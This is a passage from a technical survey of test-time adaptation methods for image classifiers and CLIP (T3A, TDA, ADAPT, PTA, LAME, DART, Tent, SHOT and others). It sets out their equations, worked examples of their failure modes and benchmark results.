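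z·tₖ + Σ A(z·p) − Σ A(z·n).

Here tₖ is the text template. The first sum runs over stored features p of images that CLIP confidently assigned to class k. The second runs over features n of images with uncertain predictions, which count as evidence against k.

The function A determines how this differs from T3A. If A(s) were proportional to the similarity s, the first sum would equal z multiplied by the sum of the stored features, and the cache would only shift the template. TDA instead uses an exponential function, such as exp(−β(1 − s)). With β = 5, a stored image with similarity 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with similarity 0.5. This lets TDA represent a class made up of several separate clusters, which a single template can't do.

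Later methods change parts of this design. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) keeps TDA's rules for filling the cache and changes only the space in which it compares images.

### Gaussian class models

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, replace the cache's sums with an explicit model of each class. Their method, ADAPT, assumes that the features of class k follow a normal distribution with mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. If the classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest value of

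(Σ⁻¹μₖ)·z − ½ μₖ·(Σ⁻¹μₖ).

This is still a linear classifier, with Σ⁻¹μₖ as the template and the second term as a constant that T3A lacks. It also differs from T3A in giving less weight to directions in which features vary widely within a class.

ADAPT starts each class mean at the class's text template. It keeps up to 16 confident test features per class in a bank and sets each mean to 90% of their weighted average plus 10% of the text template. Unlike T3A, it leaves the current image out of the update. It also estimates the covariance Σ from the bank, but with ten classes the bank holds at most 160 features of 512 numbers each, too few to invert Σ reliably, so ADAPT adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. The final prediction combines the Gaussian score with CLIP's original probabilities and the pseudo-labels of similar images in the bank.

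The table shows average accuracy in percent with a CLIP ViT-B/16. The fine-grained sets cover narrower subjects, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, and are new tasks for CLIP rather than shifted versions of an old one.

| | ImageNet and four variants | ImageNet-C | Ten fine-grained sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.1 | 25.5 | 63.5 |
| ADAPT with plain text templates | 64.7 | 27.5 | 67.4 |
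| ADAPT with GPT-written descriptions | 66.5 | 28.6 | 70.8 |

The main results use the GPT-written class descriptions. With the plain templates, the gain on the fine-grained datasets falls from 7.3 points to 4.0, so nearly half of the original gain depends on the descriptions.

Modelling the covariance Σ helps only if it is estimated from reliable data. With the bank, updating Σ as well as the means added 1.3, 2.9 and 3.3 points on the three groups of datasets, but without the bank, updating Σ cut accuracy on ImageNet-C to 9.6%.

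Zhang and colleagues also fitted the model using the true labels of the whole test set. This labelled version averaged 77.1% on the fine-grained sets, and ADAPT's gain over CLIP was about half that of the labelled version. But on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, the labelled version scored 56.5%, nearly 12 points below ADAPT, so it is not an upper bound on ADAPT's accuracy.

### One running average per class

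The closest relative of T3A for CLIP is PTA, from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. It stores no individual images, only one running average Pₖ per class. Each new image updates every class according to

Pₖ ← (1 − βₖ)Pₖ + βₖz, with βₖ = 1 − exp(−pₖ/20),

where pₖ is CLIP's original probability for class k. A class with probability 1 moves 4.9% of the way toward the new feature, and one with probability 0.1 moves 0.5% of the way. This replaces T3A's hard pseudo-labels and entropy filter. PTA then mixes in a small amount of the text template and adds the resulting probabilities to CLIP's own.

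With the same text prompts for every method, average accuracy on the ten fine-grained datasets was 65.6% for CLIP, 68.0% for TDA, 68.7% for ADAPT and 69.4% for PTA. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, PTA ran at 92% of CLIP's speed, compared with 50% for TDA and 14% for ADAPT.

EuroSAT alone accounts for 37% of PTA's gain on these datasets, and for the same share of ADAPT's gain in its own paper. Phrases for types of land use presumably make poor templates for satellite images, which leaves a lot to correct using the test features.

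When Huang, Zhang and colleagues removed the text template from the mixture, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance (0.10%). They conclude that averages of image features collapse without text to anchor them. But PTA's final prediction still includes CLIP's original probabilities, so bad templates alone seem unlikely to reduce accuracy to chance. The cause may be a numerical error, such as dividing by the norm of a template that is still zero.

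### Independent tests

Cache methods gain less when other researchers run them under the same conditions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, put more than 20 methods into one codebase. The table gives some of their results for ViT-B/16. OGA and DoTA are Gaussian class models, and OnZeta also estimates how common each class is in the test data.

| Method | Four ImageNet variants | ImageNet-C | Ten fine-grained sets |
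|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.2 | 25.5 | 63.8 |
| TDA | 58.5 | 27.9 | 66.5 |
| OGA | 58.7 | 27.4 | 66.7 |
| DoTA | 62.5 | 25.8 | 65.9 |
| OnZeta | 59.9 | 29.4 | 69.4 |

TDA gained 1.3 points on the four ImageNet variants. The usually cited figures, which *RADC* (2026) repeats, show a gain of 6.7 points, from 57.2% to 63.9%. *Training-Free Test-Time Adaptation with Brownian Distance Covariance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports gains of up to 5.9 points over CLIP and 1.4 over TDA, which would put TDA's gain over CLIP at about 4.5.

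Part of the difference may come from how many versions of each image a method uses. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested another cache method, DMN, on a CLIP ResNet-50. It gained 0.3 points on the four variants with one version of each image and 3.8 with a batch of randomly altered copies. Most of the larger gain therefore comes from combining several views of the current image rather than from using stored information from earlier images. Text prompts also differ between papers. Sheng and colleagues used the same plain prompt for every method, and TDA then gained 1.5 points on the variants and 2.3 on the fine-grained datasets.

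Methods that keep information from earlier images do relatively well on fine-grained datasets. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because these datasets often contain specialised classes, and the test images can show what those classes look like. The text templates are already good for the familiar classes in the ImageNet variants.

These methods improve accuracy but make the model's confidence less reliable. Sheng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. On the fine-grained datasets, TDA raised it from 5.7% to 9.2%. ECALP, which spreads labels across a graph of stored features, had the highest accuracy on these datasets (59.4%, compared with 55.8% for CLIP), but its calibration error was 32.2%. Greater confidence after adaptation is therefore not good evidence that accuracy has improved as much.

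## Why adjusting the classifier without labels recovers only part of the error

In Iwasawa and Matsuo's experiment on VLCS, fine-tuning the classifier with target labels raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, a gain of 10.4 points. T3A, which uses no labels, raised it from 75.5% to 78.3% with the same type of network, a gain of 2.8 points. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ. If the baseline is 75.5%, which is more likely, fine-tuning with labels gains 7.4 points, and T3A's gain is 38% of that.

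The table repeats the comparison for all four datasets, using the ResNet-50 with default settings and gains in percentage points.

| | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fine-tuned with labels | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| T3A | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| T3A's share of the labelled gain | 38% | 10% | 53% | 2% |

On average, T3A gains 1.5 of the available 10.8 points, or 14%. The 53% figure for OfficeHome is probably too high, because the fine-tuned classifier there was not the best one available.

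Other ways of adjusting the classifier without labels did no better than T3A. On the ResNet-50 with batch normalization, T3A averaged 68.5%. Training the last layer on the network's own confident predictions gave 67.9%, and training it to make more confident predictions gave 66.4%.

Some classifier error can't be detected without labels. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-Flip task, where only the labels change, training a new last layer on target labels removes most of the error, but the images alone give no evidence of the change. Lipton and colleagues note more generally that a classifier can't be corrected without target labels unless one assumes something about how the data have changed.

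### Limits set by the features and by averaging

Where classes overlap in z, T3A can do no better than the best linear classifier on the frozen features, however good its pseudo-labels are. It can do worse, because the average of a class's features is not always a good template. Suppose class A's features lie at 0°, 0° and 40°, and class B's all lie at 50°. Any boundary between 40° and 50° separates them. But if every pseudo-label is correct and the source templates have little weight, T3A puts the boundary at 26.8° and assigns A's feature at 40° to B. Logistic regression with labels would move the boundary to fix such an error, but averaging takes no account of which features are misclassified. Iwasawa and Matsuo concede that averages may be too restrictive, and suggest using more detailed statistics of each class or keeping all the reliable features.

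### Pseudo-labels that are wrong together

Wrong pseudo-labels do not always spoil the templates. Suppose there are K equally common classes with mean features m₁, …, m_K, and a share e of each support set comes from the other classes in equal parts. If the mislabelled features are otherwise typical of their true classes, then

tᵢ − tⱼ = (1 − eK/(K − 1)) (mᵢ − mⱼ).

Every difference between templates shrinks by the same factor, so the predictions are the same as with perfect pseudo-labels, provided the pseudo-label error rate e is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, half the pseudo-labels could be wrong without changing any prediction.

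T3A can tolerate many wrong predictions from the source classifier. Jang, Chung and Chung (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*, tested it with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C. On pixelated images, T3A reduced the source classifier's error from 47.9% to 37.5%. On brightened images, where the error was already low, T3A raised it from 7.0% to 7.3%.

Errors that all go in one direction are much more harmful. For example, if the source templates are at 0° for class A and 90° for class B, the boundary is at 45°. In the target domain, A's features lie at −20°, −10° and 0°, and B's at 22°, 30° and 40°. A boundary at 11° would separate the classes, but all six features are below 45°, so the source classifier labels them all A.

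With no filtering, A's support set then contains its source template and all six features, while B's contains only its source template. The new templates are

t_A ≈ (0.926, 0.143) and t_B = (0, 1),

and the boundary lies at the angle θ for which

tan θ = 0.926 / (1 − 0.143) ≈ 1.08,

which is about 47.2°. It has moved away from 11°, and accuracy is still 50%. More data of the same kind would not help. B's support set would never receive a feature, and the boundary would approach 47.7°.

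Filtering by entropy does little here because it can remove B's features from A's set but can't move them to B's. If T3A keeps four vectors per class, it discards all of B's features from A's set, but the boundary moves only to 41.0° and accuracy stays at 50%. If it keeps one vector per class, the boundary moves to 35.0°, which corrects B's feature at 40° but leaves the other two misclassified.

Something similar happens on ImageNet-C, where Jang and colleagues note that a classifier may assign most corrupted images to a small subset of its classes. With strong Gaussian noise, their network classified only 2.2% of images correctly. The test had 782 batches of 64 images, and it took 768 batches for all 1,000 classes to receive at least one feature, so some templates had not been updated until then.

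### Class proportions and the order of the stream

The earlier formula for harmless errors assumed that all classes were equally common. To see the effect of class imbalance, suppose that the mean features of classes A, B and C are unit vectors at right angles, and that the source classifier labels 10% of A's images as B but makes no other mistakes. Images of A make up 9% of B's support set when each class has 100 images, but 47% when A has 900 and the other classes still have 100 each.

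Consider an image of B whose feature is 0.6 times B's mean plus 0.4 times C's mean. With equal proportions, the image scores 0.55 for B and 0.40 for C. When A is nine times as common, the image's score for B falls to 0.32 and T3A assigns it to C, even though B and C have not changed. More data with the same proportions would not correct the error.

The order of the images can temporarily have the same effect. If the stream opens with 100 images of A, B's support set contains its source template and ten features of A. The image above would then score only 0.05 for B, and T3A would need about 20 images of B to classify it correctly. Small batches alone do little harm. In a test by Jang and colleagues on PACS, T3A's accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 81.3% for batches of 8 to 128 images.

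Methods that subtract the average target feature, such as the one by Murphy and colleagues, are also sensitive to class proportions. In the one-dimensional example with class means at −1 and +1, suppose the features do not shift but B's share rises from 50% to 90%. The overall mean rises from 0 to 0.8. Subtracting it moves B's mean to 0.2, and the source classifier then misclassifies 21% of B instead of almost none. The overall mean would also rise to 0.8 if both class means moved up by 0.8 and the proportions stayed the same. Subtracting it would then be exactly right, but the two cases can't be told apart from the mean alone.

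T3A also has no way to make a class more likely just because it has become more common. Iwasawa and Matsuo relate their templates to Bayes' rule,

P(Y | Z) = P(Z | Y) P(Y) / P(Z),

where changing a template amounts to changing P(Z | Y). The frequency of each class, P(Y), would enter through the constants c, which T3A leaves out. This may matter on TerraIncognita. In tests by Jang and colleagues with a ResNet-18, T3A lowered accuracy at one camera location from 37.2% to 36.2%, while training the last layer on confident pseudo-labels raised it to 45.2%. That kind of training can change the constants, though the templates changed too, so the cause is uncertain.

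### When only the class proportions change

Under label shift, changing only the classifier's output is exactly the right correction, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let p be the source distribution and q the target distribution, with the same p(x | y) in both. Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities on the target as

q(y | x) = p(x | y) q(y) / q(x).

On the source, p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y). Substituting this gives

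q(y | x) = p(y | x) × [q(y) / p(y)] × [p(x) / q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so one can multiply each source probability by the ratio of the new class proportion to the old one, then divide the results by their total so they add up to 1. This is equivalent to adding log(q(y)/p(y)) to the constants c. The adjustment requires the source probabilities to be correct.

If pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of the pneumonia detector's patients, the ratio of new to old frequency is 50 for pneumonia and 0.951 for "healthy". When the detector gives an X-ray a 2% probability of pneumonia, multiplying each class's probability by its ratio gives 0.02 × 50 = 1 for pneumonia and 0.98 × 0.951 = 0.932 for "healthy". The corrected probability of pneumonia is 1 / (1 + 0.932), or about 52%, so the prediction changes from "healthy" to pneumonia.

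The new proportions are usually unknown, but two methods can estimate them from unlabelled data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use an iterative procedure:

1. Start with the source proportions.
2. Correct the probabilities for every target input, using the current estimate of the proportions.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all inputs to get a new estimate.
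4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose classes A and B are equally common in the source data. In the target data, the model gives A a probability of 90% for four fifths of the inputs and 10% for the rest. The first estimate of A's share is 74%, the second is 81.8%, and the estimates converge to 87.5%. Counting predictions would give 80%, which is too low because the model mistakes more A's for B's than B's for A's.

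Lipton and colleagues use the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class. They measure it on labelled source data. If p(x | y) has not changed, these rates still hold on the target, so the share of inputs with prediction ŷ is

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y).

One can measure the left side on unlabelled target data and solve for q(y). In the example, the source classifier predicts A for 90% of A's inputs and 10% of B's. If it predicts A for 80% of the target inputs, A's share of the target data is (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 87.5%, the same answer as before. Lipton and colleagues then weight the source examples by the ratios q(y)/p(y) and retrain the model.

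Their method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are unreliable, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible and the source includes every class that occurs in the target. If the classifier predicted A equally often for both classes, the denominator above would be zero and the predictions would contain no information about the proportions. The estimate is very sensitive to sampling error when the classes are nearly indistinguishable. In the paper's bound, the squared error of the ratios grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest class, so estimating the ratio for a very rare disease takes many examples.

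Correcting for class proportions can work well when the assumption holds. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities May Significantly Improve Classification Accuracy* (Latinne et al., 2001) used the iterative procedure to label maps from remote-sensing data and raised a logistic regression's classification rate by 5.8%.

If the features shift too, the correction can increase the error. Suppose the proportions in the example stay equal, but corruption lowers the classifier's accuracy on A from 90% to 60%. The classifier then predicts A for 35% of all inputs, and the source confusion matrix puts A's share at 31% instead of the true 50%. Correcting for this supposed change would make the classifier predict A even less often, when it already predicts A too rarely.

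### Nearest neighbours and small trained modules

Jang and colleagues try to get better pseudo-labels from T3A's support sets. Their method, TAST, keeps the feature extractor frozen and adds 20 small, randomly initialised networks on top of it. For a ResNet-18, each small network turns z into a vector of 128 numbers.

For each test image, TAST finds the one to eight most similar stored features. Each small network classifies these neighbours with templates computed in its own feature space, and the neighbours' votes become the image's pseudo-label. TAST then trains the networks for one or three steps to match these pseudo-labels. The final prediction averages the neighbours' class probabilities over all 20 networks. This classifier is nonlinear in z, so the ceiling for linear classifiers does not apply to it.

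The table gives average accuracy in percent on the four domain generalization datasets.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.2 | 68.3 |
| T3A | 65.4 | 68.8 |
| TAST | 66.4 | 69.5 |

On the ResNet-18, using the neighbours without the small networks gave 65.8%, so the neighbours and the networks each contribute about half of TAST's gain over T3A. With one small network instead of 20, TAST reached 65.3%, presumably because a single random initialisation is unreliable. Its lead over T3A shrank to 0.1 to 0.4 points when the source model was trained with methods other than ERM. TAST took 4 to 15 times as long as T3A to adapt.

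TAST did not meaningfully improve on T3A on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C its error was 26.6%, about the same as T3A's 26.7%. On CIFAR-100-C its error was 60.7%, worse than both T3A's 58.3% and the 60.4% without adaptation. Voting can correct an isolated error among correctly labelled neighbours, but not when the neighbours are wrong too. In the failing example above, T3A's templates assign all of B's features to A, so B's neighbours would vote for A.

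### Correcting only the output

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022), leave the whole network unchanged, including the classifier. Their method, LAME, adjusts only the predicted probabilities, so that images with similar features get similar predictions. Let qᵢ be the vector of class probabilities that the network gives to image i. LAME looks for new vectors rᵢ that minimize

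Σᵢ KL(rᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ rᵢ·rⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ measures how similar the features of images i and j are. The first term penalises moving away from the original predictions, and the second rewards agreement between similar images. LAME solves this by repeating the update

rᵢₖ ∝ qᵢₖ exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼₖ)

until the values settle, where k is the class.

Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 40% for class A and 60% for class B. The image has two neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5 and a probability of 90% for A. The update multiplies 0.4 by e^0.9 and 0.6 by e^0.1, which raises A's probability to about 60% and changes the prediction. LAME treats each batch separately, so a bad batch can't affect later ones.

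LAME works best when neighbouring images in the stream belong to the same class. On three ordered streams, two of them from videos, it improved accuracy by an average of 6.7 points, and on ImageNetV2 images sorted by class the gain was 15 points. It also helped on shuffled streams with unequal class proportions. On shuffled, balanced streams it did not help, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by about 0.5 points. This is expected, because in a batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, an image has only about a 6% chance of sharing its class with at least one other image, so its neighbours mostly belong to other classes.

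Boudiaf and colleagues chose LAME's settings once and kept them for every test. LAME raised accuracy, averaged over all their test streams, from 56.9% to 60.7% across five network architectures.

### Learning to correct for imbalance

Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, address shifts in which the images and the class proportions change together. They start from networks that recompute their batch normalization statistics on each test batch. Recomputing these statistics works well on corrupted images but fails on imbalanced batches, for the same reason that subtracting the average feature does. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy from 71.7% to 85.2% when the classes were balanced. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, it lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 67.0%.

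The confusions that imbalance causes are similar across corruptions, so a model can learn to reverse them before deployment. Jang and Chung's method, DART, trains a small network on labelled source batches with widely varying class proportions. The network receives each batch's average predicted probabilities and a measure of how confident the predictions are. The confidence measure is necessary because extreme imbalance makes the predictions so uncertain that their average looks almost balanced. The network outputs a matrix M and a vector b, and DART replaces each vector of class scores s with sM + b. A penalty keeps this correction close to zero for balanced batches.

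The scores are linear in z, so DART in effect applies a new linear classifier to every batch. But each new template can only be a mixture of the old ones. If the source templates give no weight to a direction in z, DART can't use that direction.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For CIFAR-10-C, the ratio is the size of the most common class relative to the rarest. For ImageNet-C, the stream consists of blocks of 100 images, each dominated by one class, and the percentage is that class's expected share of the block. On ImageNet-C, Jang and Chung used a variant of DART that corrects a batch only if the imbalance seems severe.

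| | No adaptation | New batch statistics | With DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, balanced | 71.7 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 10 to 1 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 100 to 1 | 71.4 | 67.0 | 85.1 |
| PACS | 60.7 | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| OfficeHome | 60.8 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet-C, balanced | 18.0 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| ImageNet-C, 50% | 18.0 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-C, 83% | 18.0 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
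| ImageNet-C, 99.8% | 18.1 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

On CIFAR-10-C, DART removes nearly all the harm from imbalance. It helps more on PACS, where class proportions differ between domains, than on OfficeHome, where they differ little. On the most imbalanced ImageNet-C streams, however, DART performs far worse than no adaptation. Jang and Chung note that the number of possible shifts in class proportions rises sharply with the number of classes, making it harder to train for them all. DART also requires labelled source data, which may not be available for a model someone else trained.

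Combining DART with LAME did not help. On CIFAR-10-C at 100 to 1, the two together reached 81.2%, compared with 85.1% for DART without LAME.

### A harder test on ordered streams

In *BP-TTA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested LAME and several other methods on imbalanced streams of strongly corrupted images, where images of the same class tend to arrive together and the type of corruption changes over time. The table gives average error in percent. The last three rows show parts of their own method, which also trains the feature extractor.

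| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.5 | 81.9 |
| LAME | 28.5 | 75.8 | 95.0 |
| Class templates only | 50.9 | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| Balanced batches only | 25.6 | 37.8 | 67.8 |
| Templates and balanced batches | 21.8 | 36.6 | 66.8 |

LAME did well on CIFAR-10-C but raised the error by 29 points on CIFAR-100-C and 13 on ImageNet-C. These results are much worse than Boudiaf and colleagues reported, but their three ordered test streams contained no artificial corruption. Making the predictions for neighbouring images agree helps only if most of those predictions are already correct. On CIFAR-10-C, LAME cut the error on JPEG-compressed images from 30.3% to 5.0% but raised it on images with Gaussian noise from 72.3% to 78.3%. Low initial accuracy can't fully explain the failures, because LAME also raised the error on brightened CIFAR-100-C images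 from 29.5% to 40.1%. With 100 classes, it may also have merged similar classes within a batch.

LAME also had mixed results when the image style changed. With a network trained on sketches, it reduced the error on photographs from 40.8% to 32.3% but raised it on paintings from 50.2% to 56.4%.

The class templates in the table start from the source classifier's templates, as in T3A, and move toward confidently labelled test features. The method then trains the network to bring features closer to their templates. On the two CIFAR datasets, this made results worse, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues attribute to templates biased by the imbalanced stream. To correct this, they store confidently labelled images from earlier in the stream and use them to build batches with equal numbers from each predicted class. With these batches, adding the templates reduced the error on all three datasets, by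 1.0 to 3.8 points. Because the network was also trained, the experiment doesn't show how much biased templates would harm a method like T3A, which changes only the classifier.

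## Whether updating the features without labels does better

Because T3A freezes the feature extractor, it can't be more accurate than the best linear classifier on z. Methods that change the features could in principle exceed that limit, but they also have to work without labels. Most are designed to restore the statistics of the source features or to make the network's predictions more confident.

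### Recomputing the normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers. These work on channels, the separate features that a layer computes at every position in an image. For each channel, the layer replaces the value x with

γ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained parameters. At test time, the network normally uses values of μ and σ saved from the source data. The simplest way to adapt it is to recompute μ and σ on the target and leave all the weights alone.

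Suppose a shift turns every x in a channel into ax + b, with a > 0. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation aσ, so the layer with recomputed statistics outputs

γ (ax + b − aμ − b)/(aσ) + β = γ (x − μ)/σ + β,

exactly as on the source. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, describe this as the best case and tested the method on several real and artificial shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

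| Test images | Source statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with a wide black border | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 94.8 | 92.8 |

The method helped when the texture or style of the images changed. Burns and Steinhardt compare it to style transfer and suggest that it works because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. It did not help on ImageNetV2, whose images should have much the same textures as ImageNet's.

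The border does harm because each channel has a single mean for all positions. Suppose a channel has two positions. At the first, values centre on 2 for class A and 6 for class B, and the network uses a threshold of 4. At the second, values centre on 4 for both classes, so the channel's mean is 4. If a border sets the second position to 0, the mean falls to 2. Recomputing the statistics then moves the value 2 up to 4, which puts half of class A on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the border did not change the first position.

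The loss on unchanged CIFAR-10 images has a similar cause. The network had trained on randomly cropped images, so its saved statistics differ from those of whole images even without a shift. When Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the statistics on cropped test images, accuracy returned to 94.8%.

Burns and Steinhardt also found that, when class proportions change, recomputing the statistics does harm mainly in late layers. When the target contained only one class of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell below 50% if they updated all 37 normalization layers, but stayed high if they left the last 16 alone. Leaving the first 16 alone didn't help. Early channels presumably respond to edges and colours that all classes share, and late ones to particular classes. For corrupted images, the early layers are therefore the safest to realign without labels, and Lee and colleagues found that they are also the best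 to retrain with labels.

### Minimizing entropy

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer et al., 2020) recomputes the normalization statistics, then trains the normalization layers' scale and shift parameters, γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. It trains them to minimize the average entropy of the predictions. Tent takes one gradient step per batch, and the step affects only later batches.

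On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, the figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Recomputing the statistics therefore accounts for more than four fifths of Tent's gain on both datasets. When a network trained on photographs of house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, Tent reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. When the training and test datasets were swapped, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

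A two-class case shows what can go wrong. Let s be the score for class B minus the score for class A, and let p be the resulting probability of B. Then

dH/ds = −s p(1 − p).

Reducing H raises s when s is positive and lowers it when s is negative, which pushes each image's prediction further toward its current class. A prediction can change class only because all images share γ and β, and the other images may influence these parameters more than the image itself does.

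In the one-dimensional example where both class means move up by 1.5 and the threshold stays at 0, almost every input from both classes falls on B's side. Minimizing entropy through β would raise all the features and push class A further in the wrong direction. Recomputing the mean would subtract 1.5 and remove nearly all of the error. The entropy step probably helps only once most predictions are right, which may be why Tent failed when it started from an error of 71.3%.

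Entropy is also zero if the network assigns every image to the same class with certainty. Later methods are meant to make the training safer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA trains only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold, and SAR optimizes for parameters in a flat region of the entropy loss. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can still accumulate under entropy minimization.

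### Fitting the features to a frozen classifier

SHOT, from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, is the mirror image of T3A. It keeps the classifier and trains the feature extractor to match target features to the old templates, by minimizing

mean H(p(x)) + Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ − λ mean log p_ŷ(x),

where p̄ is the average of the predicted probabilities p(x) over the target, ŷ is an image's pseudo-label and λ is a tuning parameter. The first term favours confident predictions. The second is lowest when the network predicts all classes equally often, which rules out giving every image the same class. The third fits the pseudo-labels.

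To get pseudo-labels, SHOT averages the target features for each class, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages and labels once. These averages are much like T3A's templates, but SHOT uses them to label training data and still classifies with the source templates.

The main danger is matching features to the wrong template. Liang and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns an image probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% across five classes, when the image belongs to the second. Entropy minimization may push this image toward the first class. The pseudo-labels are meant to prevent this, but they depend on averages that are initially computed using the same predictions.

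The second term can favor wrong predictions when classes differ in size. Suppose class A makes up 90% of a two-class target. If every prediction is correct and certain, the first two terms add up to −0.325. If the network instead assigns half the inputs to each class with certainty, they add up to −0.693, which is a lower loss even though at least 40% of the predictions are wrong.

Liang and colleagues designed SHOT for a setting in which the whole unlabelled target dataset is available before any predictions are needed. In that setting, it raised the best average accuracy on OfficeHome from 67.6% to 71.8%.

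### The three approaches on the same networks

Iwasawa and Matsuo compared these methods with T3A on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization. All the methods adapted as the data arrived, using settings chosen on held-out source data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
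| Recomputed statistics | 71.3 | 85.8 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 66.5 |
| Tent | 75.4 | 87.0 | 66.9 | 42.6 | 68.0 |
| SHOT | 61.6 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| Pseudo-labels, whole network | 63.4 | 80.1 | 61.3 | 36.8 | 60.4 |
| T3A | 76.0 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 44.6 | 68.5 |

T3A has the highest average, but its lead over Tent is only 0.5 points. Tent is best on PACS, where the domains differ in style, and this fits Burns and Steinhardt's explanation. On TerraIncognita, every method in the table does worse than no adaptation. Most of Tent's loss there seems to come from recomputing the statistics, since doing that without any training gives almost the same accuracy.

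SHOT lost 12.7 points on VLCS and 11.2 on TerraIncognita. A version without pseudo-labels did about as badly, so wrong pseudo-labels are probably not the main cause. The term that favours equal class proportions is a more likely cause, because both datasets have very uneven class sizes. Iwasawa and Matsuo also put SHOT at a disadvantage by making it adapt in a single pass through the data and by leaving out the label smoothing it normally uses in source training.

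Tent does worse than T3A partly because its settings are hard to choose without target labels. When Iwasawa and Matsuo used target labels to choose them, Tent did about as well as T3A. Still, updating the features without labels removes only part of the error. Tent gained 2.9 points on PACS, whereas fine-tuning a whole ResNet-50 with target labels gained about 10, although that network had no batch normalization.

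### Updating one part without labels

Lee and colleagues repeated their surgical fine-tuning experiment without labels. They used the objective from MEMO, an earlier method that makes several altered copies of a test image, averages the network's predictions for them and minimizes the entropy of that average. In one version they reset the network after each image, and in the other (online) they kept the updates. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 10 corruptions for CIFAR-10-C and 14 for ImageNet-C. "Early blocks" means the first two blocks on CIFAR-10-C and the first block on ImageNet-C.

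| Part updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Whole network | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| Early blocks | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Updating the whole network worked best when Lee and colleagues reset it after each image, but the network collapsed on ImageNet-C when they let the updates accumulate across images. Freezing the later layers prevented the collapse and made the accumulated updates useful. The advantage was much larger on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C, where updating only the first layer made no real difference.

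Updating the last layer had almost no effect. This fits the view that corruption needs correcting near the input, but it is weak evidence against T3A, because T3A averages features instead of minimizing entropy. In Iwasawa and Matsuo's comparison, minimizing entropy through the last layer lowered average accuracy, while T3A raised it on the same network.

### Different shifts favour different methods

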